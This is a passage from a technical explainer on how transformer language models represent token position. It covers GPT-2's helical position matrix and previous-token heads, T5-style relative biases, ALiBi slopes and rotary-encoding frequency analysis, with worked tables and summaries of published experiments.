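GPT-2 could still be using the helix despite this result. The helix makes one turn every 512 positions, so a group of ten covers only 7 degrees, and averaging it reduces the helix's radius by less than 0.1%. Even a group of 100 reduces it by only about 6%. Averaging removes the differences within a group but keeps the overall curve, so GPT-2 may depend heavily on approximate position, and the breakdown with larger groups suggests that it does. The test presumably also blends row 0 with the rows after it, which could disturb the attention sink, an effect unrelated to the helix.

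L0H4 and L0H7 are the only heads in the first two layers that change much when the rows are averaged. Both attend mainly to the last five tokens, so they would be expected to need precise position information. According to *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, L0H7 is also the best of the 12 at matching word pieces from their token vectors alone, scoring 0.88 at separating true continuations from other tokens, where 0.5 is chance.

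### Where the missing precision comes from

The causal mask gives the model a second source of position information. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token a weight of 1/(i + 1) at position i, so its output varies with i. This signal alone isn't precise enough late in a text, because the weight changes by only 0.000004 between positions 500 and 501.

Heads that average over a limited range could do better, because averaging smooths the table. If the rows come in groups of ten and a head averages the position vectors of the last 50 tokens, each step adds a token from the newest group and drops one from the group five back. The average therefore changes by nearly equal amounts at each step, even within a group. With groups of 100, all 50 tokens lie in the same group about half the time, and the average doesn't change during those steps.

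This is an inference from the table of heads, not a measurement. It fits where performance fails, since six first-layer heads average over about 50 tokens. One could check it by giving GPT-2 averaged rows and measuring whether the flat stretches disappear after the first layer.

Position information changes between layers. Feeding GPT-2 one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average activation isolates the part that varies with position. By layer 2, this part forms a different helix from the one in P, and it is nearly the same whichever word is repeated. The two helices lie in nearly the same three-dimensional space, with angles of only 8 to 10 degrees between their subspaces, but they are placed quite differently within it. A probe or intervention built from P can therefore fail in later layers even though those layers clearly contain position information.

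Heads in layers 1 and 2 appear to help maintain positional information. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) identifies five heads, L1H2, L1H3, L1H8, L1H10 and L2H7, that write the current token's position again.

### How GPT-2 finds the previous token

In GPT-2 small, 69 of the 144 heads give more attention on average to the previous token than to the token at any other distance, though most do so only weakly. L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined, and L4H11 gives it about 100 times as much.

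Early previous-token heads such as L2H2 attend to the previous token indirectly. Near the current token, their scores rise with position, as in the quarter-turn example, and the mask hides the later tokens, which would score highest. The current token should then receive the most attention, but its score is unusually low, so the previous token has the highest score.

The low score comes from comparing content. L2H2 attends less to tokens that resemble the current one, and the current token resembles itself most. A negative diagonal part in Song and Zhong's split would have this effect. A weakness of this mechanism is that it also suppresses the previous token when the same word occurs twice in a row, and the previous-token pattern does break down at such repetitions.

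If the head ignores the current token and its scores fall by s for each place back, the previous token receives a share 1 − e^(−s) of the attention. Giving the previous token twice as much attention as all earlier tokens combined needs s = 1.1, and giving it 100 times as much needs s = 4.6. A slope as steep as 4.6 is hard to get from smooth position vectors, especially in later layers, where word signals mix into the position directions.

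L4H11 reaches the higher ratio in a different way. Its scores have a bright line one place before the main diagonal rather than a dark line on it. It appears to combine information from six earlier heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7), each of which marks the previous token imperfectly.

Two interventions support this account. The first averages the position information in the activations in groups of ten. This severely damages L2H2 when applied just before layer 2, but does little damage to L4H11 when applied just before layer 4. L2H2 therefore does need fine-grained position information, but takes it from the activations that reach it rather than directly from P. The second intervention leaves P intact and prevents every fifth token from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3. This disrupts L4H11's attention, as expected if earlier heads supply its information.

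L4H11 also affects the output, since later heads use its signal to copy text. These heads find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict the word that followed. In one prompt, GPT-2 predicts "turtle" with 99% confidence. Redirecting L4H11's attention to wrong tokens and doubling its output lowers "turtle" to 26% and makes "pirate" the top prediction at 65%. Without the doubling, the prediction hardly changes, so other heads probably supply the same information.

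The evidence for this sequence of steps comes from very few prompts. The attention plots mostly show 50-token excerpts of web text, and the changes in output come from short copying examples. Average loss on a large sample, with error bars for each group size, would be a much better measure of how much precision GPT-2 needs. Some independent evidence supports the role of the mask. GPT-2 small completes three-letter acronyms with a circuit of eight heads, and some of these heads also use position information that comes mainly from the mask's effect on attention.

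### Moving the starting position

If a model used only the distances between tokens, giving a sentence rows 100 to 110 instead of rows 0 to 10 would not change its predictions. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* tests this by adding the same number to every position in a sentence. It evaluates GPT-2, OPT, RoBERTa and the encoder-decoder model BART on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

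Performance fell sharply for every model except RoBERTa. For GPT-2, more than 70% of sentences had their lowest perplexity at k = 0. OPT-350M handled shifts better than a GPT-2 of similar size, although both have periodic position vectors, so periodicity does not determine how well a model handles them.

Part of the initial damage came from special tokens. All models did much worse when the summary or start token moved with the sentence than when it stayed at the first position. Adding another separator before the sentence helped further. The published results include both corrections. The first correction makes sense for GPT-2 because its attention sink depends on row 0.

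The remaining drop isn't clean evidence that GPT-2's position vectors lack shift-invariance. In training, a token at position 101 always has 101 tokens before it, but in the shifted test it has only one or two. Its position vector then indicates a place far into the text, while the causal mask still makes it one of the first tokens. If the model combines both sources, it gets conflicting position information, which did not occur in training. RoBERTa has no causal mask, so this conflict can't arise, which may explain why it is the exception.

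Filling the earlier positions with real text would avoid the conflict, but that text would also affect the predictions. Averaging over many unrelated openings would reduce this problem. The shifted-start test measures how the whole model behaves under an unusual input, so a failure can come from P, the mask, the special tokens or the later layers.

Across six tasks and OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, shifting the starting position usually lowered accuracy, often more in the larger models. The effect was inconsistent, though, and many prompts did best at a nonzero starting position. Fine-tuning didn't remove the problem. Models fine-tuned at one shift did worse at others, and even models trained and tested at the same nonzero shift did worse than with no shift.

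### Measuring distance along the curve

Later layers of a model may sometimes need the distance between two tokens as a number, which attention scores alone don't provide. In *How transformers can compute distances along a curve locally* (2025), Gibson proposes a method inspired by how GPT-2 appears to measure the distance between two copies of a word.

Two heads first write the difference between the two position vectors into the activation. Over a short distance, the curve is almost straight, so this difference is roughly the distance multiplied by the curve's local direction. The direction changes along the curve, so the model also needs information about where on the curve it is.

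The feed-forward step solves this with reference points spaced along the curve, each with its own pair of neurons. Both neurons become active near their reference point. The difference signal slightly raises one neuron's activity and lowers the other's, so subtracting one activity from the other cancels any noise they share and leaves the distance. Gibson compares this to twisted-pair cables, which cancel interference in the same way.

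The method works only if distant parts of the curve stay well apart, since otherwise the wrong neurons activate. GPT-2's helix can meet this condition if its turns are far enough apart along the axis. A longer curve needs more reference points and therefore more neurons.

This is a toy construction, and Gibson does not establish that GPT-2 uses it. The first feed-forward step is largely insensitive to the main position directions, so it is unlikely to contain neurons that detect points on the curve, although a few could be hard to see in an average over all 3,072. One could test this causally by identifying candidate pairs, changing the difference between their activities, and checking whether GPT-2 then behaves as if the copied word were nearer or farther away.

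## Learned relative biases: reading distance directly from T5-style weights

A head in GPT-2 has to work out the distance between two tokens from their position vectors. Some models instead give each head a learned number for each distance and add it to the attention score. This number is a relative bias, and a model that has one can do without position vectors. The best-known example is T5, a Google model with an encoder that reads text and a decoder that writes it, which Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. The score between tokens i and j in head h is

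sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ + b_h(bucket(i − j))

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key, and the bucket is a range of distances that share one bias.

The formula does not scale the query-key product. Raffel and colleagues add the bias directly to the softmax input at its stored value. *Multiplicative Position-aware Transformer Models for Language Understanding* instead adds the bias before dividing by √d_k, so a stored value of 4 would contribute only 0.5 in a head with 64-dimensional keys. Checking another model's code before reading its weights will show whether its biases are scaled.

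Each head has 32 biases, which all layers share. With 12 heads, the encoder of T5's base model has 384 position parameters, compared with 786,432 in GPT-2 small's position matrix. Sharing keeps the table small but makes it harder to interpret, because the curve for head 3 applies to twelve heads, one in each layer, with different query and key weights. The same bias could dominate in a layer where content scores are small and hardly matter in one where they are large.

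### Exact and logarithmic buckets

Each short distance has its own bucket, and so its own bias, while longer distances share buckets. *Attention Alignment and Flexible Positional Embeddings Improve Transformer Length Extrapolation* (Chi, Fan and Rudnicky, 2023) gives the rule for the encoder, which uses half of the buckets for earlier tokens and half for later ones. From distance 8 onwards, an earlier token at distance D falls in bucket 8 + 8 log(D/8)/log 16, rounded down and capped at 15.

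| Bucket | Distance to the earlier token |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | 0 to 7, one bucket each |
| 8 | 8–11 |
| 9 | 12–15 |
| 10 | 16–22 |
| 11 | 23–31 |
| 12 | 32–45 |
| 13 | 46–63 |
| 14 | 64–90 |
| 15 | 91 and above |

Raffel and colleagues describe the ranges as growing up to a distance of 128, but under this rule the encoder puts all distances of 91 or more in the same bucket. Later tokens use buckets 17 to 31 in the same way. Bucket 16 would be for a later token at distance zero, which cannot exist, so training never uses it and its value is meaningless.

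The decoder attends only to the current and earlier tokens, so it can use all 32 buckets for them. The formula in *Functional Interpolation for Relative Positions Improves Long Context Transformers* (2023) gives each distance from 0 to 15 its own bucket, groups larger distances logarithmically, and puts all distances from 113 upwards in the last bucket.

Unlike a position matrix, these biases set no maximum text length, because the last bucket covers all larger distances. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) trained a language model with T5's bias on 512 tokens at a time, and its predictions kept improving with up to about 600 extra tokens at test time.

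### From biases to attention weights

If all content scores are equal, the softmax of the biases gives the attention weights. Suppose a decoder head can see five tokens and has the biases in the second column below. The last column shows the weights if the token four places back has a content score 3 higher than the others.

| Places back | Bias | e^bias | Weight, equal content | Weight, content match four back |
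|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 59.2% | 37.9% |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 21.8% | 13.9% |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| 4 | −1 | 0.37 | 2.9% | 37.9% |

Based on position alone, this is a moderately strong previous-token head. A difference of 1 between two biases changes the ratio of their attention weights by a factor of e, or about 2.7. The biases already form a curve over distance, so we don't need a similarity matrix, principal components or a query-key matrix to read them.

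The matrix of biases for a whole text is a Toeplitz matrix by construction, so its R² on Wennberg and Henter's measure is 1 even before training. Shift-invariance, which was an empirical finding in BERT and ALBERT, is therefore guaranteed here. Training determines the shape of each curve, including any difference between the biases for earlier and later tokens.

### What the curve leaves out

As in a row of PMPᵀ, only the differences between a head's biases matter, not their overall level. A head with biases between 4 and 5 is no more positional than one with biases between −0.5 and 0.5. Subtracting each head's bias at distance zero before plotting makes the heads comparable.

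The buckets also hide detail at long range. If a head needed to attend exactly 50 tokens back, its encoder bias would have to favour every distance from 46 to 63 equally. A flat stretch at the far end of a curve does not show that the model learned to ignore distance there. Raffel and colleagues point out that later layers can become sensitive to longer distances by combining local information from earlier layers.

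A bias applies to each token separately, so a bucket's total weight depends on how many tokens it contains. At position 1,000 in a decoder, the last bucket holds 888 tokens. If their bias is 4 below that of the current token, each receives 1.8% as much weight as the current token, but together they receive 16 times as much. A head whose bias curve looks strongly local can therefore place most of its attention on distant tokens.

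This effect probably contributes to a problem that Chi and colleagues measured in the encoder of Flan-T5-XL, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. When they lengthened the input of a retrieval task from 512 to about 15,000 tokens, the largest attention weight fell from 0.28 to 0.12 on average. Lowering the softmax temperature, which multiplies all scores by the same factor, sharpened the attention again. In the hardest version of another task, finding one line among 680, it raised accuracy from 26% to 62%. The factor also multiplies the biases, so the bias curve the model applies is steeper than the one stored in its weights.

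### Curves in trained models

Chi and colleagues plotted the biases of two Flan-T5-XL heads. Head 1 favours nearby tokens, while head 27 suppresses them and leaves distant ones accessible. *Position IDs Matter* (2024) describes T5's biases as decaying with distance, which fits head 1 but not head 27. The plots show 15,000 positions around a central token, and all but 181 fall into the two end buckets, so the bucketing makes most of each curve flat.

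Chaabouni, Dessì and Kharitonov (2021), in *Can Transformers Jump Around Right in Natural Language?*, trained much smaller models with similar biases on SCAN, an artificial task that turns instructions such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Their models have a separate set of biases for each head in each layer, with one bias for each distance up to a limit of 2, 4 or 6 places. In their hardest test, "jump" appears only on its own in training but within longer instructions in testing. A model with a learned gate on its attention output solved 17.2% of these cases, and adding the biases raised this to 43.0%.

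They then took the most accurate single model, which solved about 60%, and applied the softmax to each head's biases, as in the example above. They list 14 of its 64 self-attention heads as dominated by particular distances. Most of these 14 are biased towards distances within the limit, while some other heads are strongly biased towards the end values, which stand for everything further away. This may explain why learned biases did better than a hard cut-off at the same kind of limit, which scored 33.6%.

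The plot supports their view that local attention helps with SCAN, but it covers only one successful model. Plotting failed models too would show whether local heads distinguish them from successful ones. The plot also shows each end value as if it applied to one token, although it can apply to many. Finally, the biases were added to an ordinary transformer that already receives position vectors, so a head with flat biases could still use position.

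When each distance has its own bias instead of sharing a bucket with others, the biases show how far a model's positional preferences extend. *Attention Needs to Focus* (Fu, Song et al., 2026) plots such biases in all layers and heads for every distance up to 1,024 tokens, the length of the training texts. The biases had a clear effect only within about 100 tokens. In models that also used ALiBi or rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys according to position, this range shrank to about 20 tokens.

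A range of 100 tokens suggests that T5's coarse long-range buckets lose little when a model predicts ordinary text. It doesn't show that distant tokens are unimportant, since the model can still attend to them through content scores. Beyond 20 tokens, the biases learned alongside rotary encoding fluctuate periodically, and Fu and colleagues see no useful pattern in them. They attribute this to distant tokens getting too little attention under rotary encoding for the biases to be learned. Whatever the cause, this is another reason not to treat a periodic pattern in trained weights as evidence of a function.

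### When content outweighs the bias

Measuring how much a head depends on its bias requires running the model on text. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski, 2026) introduces a masked-word model that makes this easy to measure. The model has six layers of six heads and keeps each token's content and position in separate vectors. A head's score is the sum of a content score, a score from the position vectors and a T5-style bias. The start and end markers have their own biases that don't depend on distance, because their positions are arbitrary.

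For each head, they removed one of the three parts before the softmax and measured how much the attention weights changed, averaging over 500 Wikipedia documents. None of the 36 heads depended mainly on the bias. Nine specialised in content, and position vectors strongly affected the rest. The bias mostly supported the content heads. In two heads of the last layer, it stopped tokens from attending to themselves, so the heads could find similar words elsewhere. On its own, the bias curve for such a head would show a dip at distance zero but not that the head matches words.

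These results don't carry over directly to T5, which has no position vectors alongside its relative biases. The scores are also normalised within each head, so they measure only the relative importance of the three parts, not how strongly the head uses each one.

### Vectors for distances, and fixed slopes

An earlier method has no single curve per head. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, learn a vector a_D for each signed distance D = j − i and add it to the key. The score becomes

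qᵢ · (kⱼ + a_D)/√d_k

Distances beyond a maximum of k places share the vector for k, which leaves 2k + 1 vectors. All heads use these same vectors.

The positional part, qᵢ · a_D, depends on the query. Suppose the vector for one place back is (2, 0) and the vector for two places back is (0, 2). A token with the query (1, 0) then favours the previous token, while a token with the query (0, 1) favours the one before that. Averaging over many queries would give a curve over distance, but here it could be flat even though both tokens have a clear preference. The vectors form a small table with one row per distance, so similarity matrices and principal components apply to it, though again the heads may not use the patterns these reveal.

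ALiBi has a curve for each head, but training doesn't normally change it. Press and colleagues subtract m(i − j) from query i's score for an earlier token j, using a slope m fixed in advance. For eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. With equal content scores, a token's weight halves every 1.4 places in the steepest head and every 177 places in the shallowest. These distances are the same in every eight-head model with the standard slopes, whatever its training data.

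Press and colleagues chose the slopes after trying about ten sets by hand. They also tried learning them, but the resulting models did not handle longer texts well. Fu and colleagues found that trainable slopes hardly move from their standard starting values, and they suggest that the initial decay is too strong for the model to learn anything better. A trained slope may therefore reflect little more than its initial value. In an ALiBi model, it is more informative to examine what kinds of content matching the steep-slope and shallow-slope heads learn.

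### A curve made of Gaussian bumps

The smooth functions that Wennberg and Henter fitted to ALBERT's heads lie between T5's free values and ALiBi's fixed lines. The positional score for a token k places ahead, or behind if k is negative, is a sum of bumps:

f(k) = Σ aₛ exp(−|bₛ|(k − cₛ)²)

Each bump has a height a, a width that shrinks as b grows, and a centre c. A bump with a = 4, b = 1 and c = −1 adds 4 to the score of the previous token, 1.5 to each of that token's two neighbours and almost nothing elsewhere. A head that attends to the previous token has a tall, narrow bump at −1, and a next-token head has one at +1. A head that attends to several tokens on either side has a wide bump near zero, and a head that depends little on position has a nearly flat function. With five bumps for each of 12 heads in 12 layers, the method needs 2,160 parameters.

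Far from the centres, f approaches zero, so a head can favour distant tokens only through a negative bump around the query's own position. The formula can't reproduce a bias that keeps falling with distance, as ALiBi's does. It also builds local smoothness into every curve, as T5 builds in shift-invariance.

The curves in the published plots reproduce the patterns of a pretrained ALBERT, so the head types they show are not an independent discovery either. Wennberg and Henter report that similar types appeared quickly in preliminary experiments that trained models from scratch with only these functions. When they added the functions to ALBERT and kept its position vectors, the median score rose on seven of eight language tasks, though usually by less than one point. In that setup, the added curve describes only part of how a head uses position.

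### What remains in the activations

A relative bias changes a head's attention weights but adds nothing to the vectors. If a text consists of one repeated word, the values in a layer are identical at every position, and any weighted average of them is the same vector. The activations then don't depend on position, however steep the bias. Fu and colleagues observed this in BLOOM, a large language model with ALiBi, where the activations for a repeated word were almost identical at every position. Repeating a word, which isolates position information in GPT-2, therefore doesn't work in a model that relies on a bias alone.

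On ordinary text, the activations of a model with only relative biases contain limited information about a token's position. Lequeu and colleagues trained a linear probe to predict position from a token's activation. Its R² never exceeded 0.50 for such a model, but was 0.99 in the first two layers of a model with ordinary position vectors. Tokens near either end of a text have few neighbours on one side, which may account for some of the position information in the relative-bias model.

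The position vectors in the separated model, which also has relative biases, are unusually simple. Two principal components account for 94.1% of their variance, and both are slow waves. In the model with ordinary position vectors and no biases, the first two components account for 23.4% and consist mostly of high frequencies. The separated model's position vectors have only 48 entries, but two components would account for just 7% of the variance in random vectors of that size, and 76% in a long random walk in many dimensions. A plausible explanation is that the biases handle nearby distances, so the position vectors only have to encode a token's approximate place in the text. However, the separated model's word predictions also don't use its position vectors directly, unlike the other model's. Retraining the separated model without the biases would show whether they are responsible.

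## Rotary encoding: what the weights still show

T5 stores its distance curves as trained numbers, but a model with rotary encoding (RoPE) has no trained position numbers. It rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, using frequencies fixed before training. Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma both use RoPE. They have no P to plot, but their query and key weights still show which frequencies each head relies on and, in some heads, which distances get more attention.

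### The score as a sum of cosines

Rotary encoding groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and gives each pair its own frequency ω. It turns the query's pair at position i through the angle ωi, and the key's matching pair at position j through ωj. Suppose the query's pair has length a and angle α before turning, and the key's pair has length b and angle β. The dot product of two arrows in a plane is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

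ab cos(ω(i − j) + α − β)

Write D = i − j for the number of places back, A = ab for the amplitude and φ = α − β for the phase. The whole score, before the usual division by √d_k, is

Σ A cos(ωD + φ)

with one term for each pair. The positions i and j enter only through D.

The standard frequencies use the sinusoidal encoding's formula, with the head's size d_k in place of d. They range from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. In Llama 3, the lowest frequency is about 1/500,000.

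An encoding that depends only on distance almost has to use waves. A blog post from the trading firm Jane Street assumes that the encoding acts linearly on queries and keys, varies continuously and depends only on relative position. Shifting by s places and then by t must then equal shifting by s + t. The only matrices that satisfy this rule produce rotations, exponential growth or decay, polynomial terms, or combinations of these. Shift-invariance also pushes the components of a smooth position matrix towards waves, but a rotary model has them before training starts.

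### Why the rotation table is not a position matrix

Software often computes the cosines and sines once and keeps them in a table with one row per position. This table is easy to mistake for P. In the comments on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix*, a reader plotted "positional embeddings" for GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Pythia 14M. The reader reported that three dimensions explained almost everything in GPT-2, while the other two models seemed to use all their dimensions. Another reader pointed out that Mistral and Pythia have no positional embedding matrix, and the first agreed that the plots for those models probably showed the rotary table.

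That would explain the contrast. With 128-dimensional heads and the standard frequencies, 36 of the 64 pairs complete at least one cycle within 1,000 positions, and each contributes about the same variance, so no three components could capture most of it. Plotting an untrained model with the same settings is a quick way to catch the mistake, because the plot would be exactly the same.

### A two-frequency head

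For example, a head might have just two frequencies, 1 and 0.1, each with an amplitude of 4 after the division by √d_k. Phases of −1 and −0.1 make both waves peak at D = 1, one token back, so the score is 4 cos(D − 1) + 4 cos(0.1(D − 1)). The last column gives the attention weights from the final token of an eight-token text.

| Places back | Fast wave | Slow wave | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
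| 0 | 2.16 | 3.98 | 6.14 | 8.8% |
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 | 56.3% |
| 2 | 2.16 | 3.98 | 6.14 | 8.8% |
| 3 | −1.66 | 3.92 | 2.26 | 0.2% |
| 4 | −3.96 | 3.82 | −0.14 | 0.0% |
| 5 | −2.61 | 3.68 | 1.07 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.13 | 3.51 | 4.64 | 2.0% |
| 7 | 3.84 | 3.30 | 7.14 | 23.9% |

This is a previous-token head, but it also gives almost a quarter of its attention to the token seven places back, where the fast wave has nearly returned to its peak and the slow wave has hardly fallen. A real head with 64 rotated coordinates has 32 frequencies, whose waves return to their peaks at different distances and partly cancel elsewhere.

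### A different query-key matrix for every distance

In GPT-2, one matrix M = W_Q W_Kᵀ describes how a head compares two activations. In a rotary head, the rotation comes between the query and key weights, so the matrix becomes

M_D = W_Q R_D W_Kᵀ

where R_D turns each pair through its own angle ωD. M₀ is the ordinary M, and it describes only how a token compares with itself.

However, the matrices for different distances are closely related. Each frequency contributes a fixed matrix C multiplied by cos(ωD) and a fixed matrix S multiplied by sin(ωD), so 64 fixed matrices describe every distance for a head with 32 frequencies. Some models rotate only part of each head. Pythia, a family of open research models, rotates a quarter of the coordinates. Its 410-million-parameter version has 64-dimensional heads, so each head has only eight frequencies. The other 48 coordinates add a term that is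 the same at every distance.

C and S are still matrices, so they give an amplitude and a phase only for a specific pair of activations. The same head can therefore favour the previous token for one word and a token ten places back for another. *LLM Biases* (2026) concludes that this mixing of distance and content makes it hard to isolate a positional factor, and that rotary encoding does not necessarily favour either recent or early tokens.

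The designers of rotary encoding suggested that it makes attention fade with distance. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues showed in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) that this depends on the queries and keys. If every query and key is the same vector, there is no phase difference between them, and the attention score tends to fall with distance. But for any nonzero query and any distance, some key makes the score peak at that distance. For random Gaussian queries and keys, the average score is zero at every distance.

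Rotary encoding simplifies one aspect of reading the weights. A single column of P means little because a rotation can mix the columns without changing the model, but in a rotary head, mixing two pairs with different frequencies would change the scores. The only changes that preserve the scores are turning a pair's query and key weights through the same angle, or enlarging either the query or key weights and shrinking the other by the same factor. Neither changes A or φ. Each pair has a known frequency, so a Fourier transform is unnecessary.

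Assigning weights to frequencies requires knowing which coordinates form a pair. Some implementations pair neighbouring coordinates, while others pair each coordinate in the first half of the vector with the corresponding one in the second half. Using the wrong pairing gives a plausible but meaningless plot.

### Strength at each frequency

For each frequency, the simplest measurement from the weights is the norm of its two W_Q columns multiplied by the norm of its two W_K columns. A large product means that the head can produce a large amplitude at that frequency. The product is better than either norm alone because it doesn't change when one matrix grows and the other shrinks by the same factor. However, it counts all input directions equally, although real activations may lie mostly in directions orthogonal to these columns.

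Barbero and colleagues avoided that problem by measuring the activations. They ran Gemma 7B on ten Shakespeare quotations and averaged the length of the query and key vectors at each of the 128 frequencies. These lengths set an upper limit on what a frequency can add to the attention score. Low frequencies had by far the largest values in every layer, while high frequencies stood out mainly in the first and last layers. The value vectors, which rotary encoding does not change, showed no such imbalance.

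In the first layer, heads 5 and 8 use high frequencies unusually heavily. One attends to the current token and the other to the previous token, whatever the words are. The cosine formula gives reason to expect this, since a wave of 1 radian per token separates neighbours far better than one of 1/10,000.

Barbero and colleagues proposed that low frequencies carry meaning instead, because their rotation barely affects a comparison between two words. In one of their examples, which mixes the two uses, a head attends to an apostrophe if it is the previous token, apparently using high frequencies to detect it. Otherwise, the head attends to the start marker through a low-frequency band.

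They tested the idea by training models the size of Gemma 2B from scratch with some of the rotations removed. The table gives perplexity on two datasets, where lower is better.

| Coordinates rotated | Wiki | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.4627 | 6.4429 |
| All but the slowest quarter | 4.4414 | 6.4422 |
| All but the fastest quarter | 4.4592 | 6.4683 |
| Only the fastest quarter | 4.5302 | 6.5111 |
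| None | 4.8594 | 6.6429 |

Removing the slowest rotations did no harm, so the model doesn't need them at this text length. Removing them improved results by only 0.5% on one dataset and almost nothing on the other, which is weak evidence that they were hurting performance. Rotating only the fastest quarter of the coordinates recovers most of the benefit of rotary encoding, which makes it less surprising that a model like Pythia rotates only some of them.

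### Low frequencies also measure distance

The division into fast frequencies for position and slow ones for meaning now looks too simple. Even Gemma's slowest pair rotates by nearly 0.9 radian over an 8,000-token text, which is enough to cut its contribution to the attention score by about a third if that contribution starts at its peak. *On the token distance modeling ability of higher RoPE attention dimension* (2024) found that low frequencies distinguish token distances in long texts better than high ones do.

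*How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) offers an explanation based on the training data. A wave of frequency ω can order distances only up to π/ω places, which is half a cycle, because the cosine then starts to rise again. A higher frequency separates nearby distances more clearly but covers a shorter range. If the relevant information reaches W places back, the best single frequency is therefore π/W, the highest one that can order all the distances up to W.

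The theory was tested on an attention-only model with two layers and one head per layer. The training sequences had 4,096 positions, divided into blocks that shared a hidden value of +1 or −1, with random noise added at each position. The model always had to retrieve the value 16 positions back, and only the block length changed, from 32 to 2,048. For each trained model, the geometric mean frequency in the second layer was calculated by weighting each frequency by its average squared amplitude. This mean fell as the blocks grew, closely following 3.02 divided by the block length, compared with the theory's prediction of π (about 3.14) divided by the block length.

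The agreement is impressive for such a simple theory, though the theorem's result follows mostly from the assumption that the wave stays in its first half-cycle over the whole width W. Under that assumption, the preferred frequency is always the highest one allowed, however the relevant information is spread within that width. A real head can combine several frequencies, so this limit need not apply to it. The geometric mean can also be the same for a head that uses one middling frequency and a head that uses a fast one and a slow one.

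Two other results are consistent with this. Wu and colleagues trained 12-layer models on artificial mathematics problems that needed 2, 5 or 10 operations, and the longer problems led to lower frequencies across the layers. *AdaRoPE* (2026) reports that the frequencies a one-layer, one-head model uses depend on the size of the window it has to search.

In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, Wu and colleagues found a nearly even spectrum before training and a strong concentration at low frequencies afterwards. The trained spectrum was much the same for general instructions and school mathematics. So although a rotary model can't learn its frequencies, it does learn how strongly each head uses them. Processing language involves many distances at once, from neighbouring words to whole passages, so a strong low-frequency band is consistent with long-range position information as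 well as with Barbero and colleagues' channels for meaning, and strength per frequency alone isn't enough to distinguish the two.

### Finding previous-token heads in the weights

The balance between the C and S matrices gives information that strength alone does not. Since cos(−ωD) equals cos(ωD), the C terms give two activations the same score whichever comes first. The S terms change sign when the order reverses, so a head needs them to distinguish "one place before" from "one place after".

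In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) compared the share of each head's rotary weights that lies in S with how strongly the head attends to the previous token. The rank correlations were 0.53 and 0.42 in two Pythia models and 0.50 in Llama-3-8B. In Llama, the previous-token heads also had their S weights mostly at high frequencies (a correlation of 0.68), which supports that part of Barbero and colleagues' account. The same calculation, using made-up pairs, found no such correlation in GPT-2 and two other models with learned position vectors.

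Like R² for a similarity matrix, this share needs a baseline. Random weights split evenly between C and S, so an untrained head scores 0.5. The main previous-token heads in the 160-million- and 410-million-parameter Pythia models reached only 0.578 by the end of training. They stand out because the other heads score lower. A threshold taken from one model may not work for another.

Li also removed the S terms from one head at a time and measured the loss on repeated random sequences, which a model can predict only by copying.

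| Model | Head with the largest effect | Rank as previous-token head | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | layer 5, head 2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 |
| Pythia-1.4B | layer 1, head 11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 |
| Llama-3-8B | layer 14, head 26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 |

In every model, the most damaging head to remove was one of the two strongest previous-token heads. But 92–99% of the heads in each model changed the loss by less than 0.01 when removed, including other strong previous-token heads. The weights can therefore show that a head attends by position, but not whether the model depends on it.

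S shares can't identify the previous-token head in advance either. Li followed the two smaller Pythia models through 22 checkpoints each. At step 512, when the future previous-token head was partly formed, its S share was among the lowest 4% in the model. By step 1,000, the head worked almost perfectly and its S share was in the top tenth.

A previous-token head can even work without the S terms. Li trained two-layer rotary models with a penalty that drove these terms to zero. The models took about 1.4 times as long to learn a copying task, but their previous-token heads still peaked one place back. Without S terms, the score curve is symmetric, so it must also peak one place ahead, but the mask hides that token. Such a curve needs some negative C terms to lower the score at distance zero.

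Position schemes also affect M₀, the matrix for distance zero. Matrices that rotate vectors have complex eigenvalues, and Li ranked each model's heads by the imaginary share of their eigenvalues. In the three rotary models, the five strongest previous-token heads had median ranks between the 79th and 89th percentiles. In the four models with learned vectors or ALiBi, the medians were between the 14th and 26th. Li's explanation is that learned vectors let a head find a neighbour by matching similar vectors, which is a symmetric operation. The two groups don't overlap, but with seven models the lowest possible p-value is 0.029.

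### An average distance curve

For a curve like that of the two-frequency head, one needs a typical query and a typical key. Replacing every query with the mean query and every key with the mean key, both taken before rotation, gives an average distance curve:

c(D) = Σ |q̄||k̄| cos(ωD + φ̄)

where q̄ and k̄ are the parts of the two means at frequency ω and φ̄ is the angle between them. This is the closest equivalent to a T5 head's bias curve, but it is reliable only if the actual queries and keys stay near their means.

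In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that give, on average, at least a tenth of their attention to the token at one particular distance. They found such heads for distances below five in Gemma-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Most of these heads kept more than half of that attention when the text was replaced with random tokens. In these heads, the rows of at least one of the query and key matrices point in nearly the same direction. On average, the top singular direction accounts for over 90% of that matrix's squared Frobenius norm.

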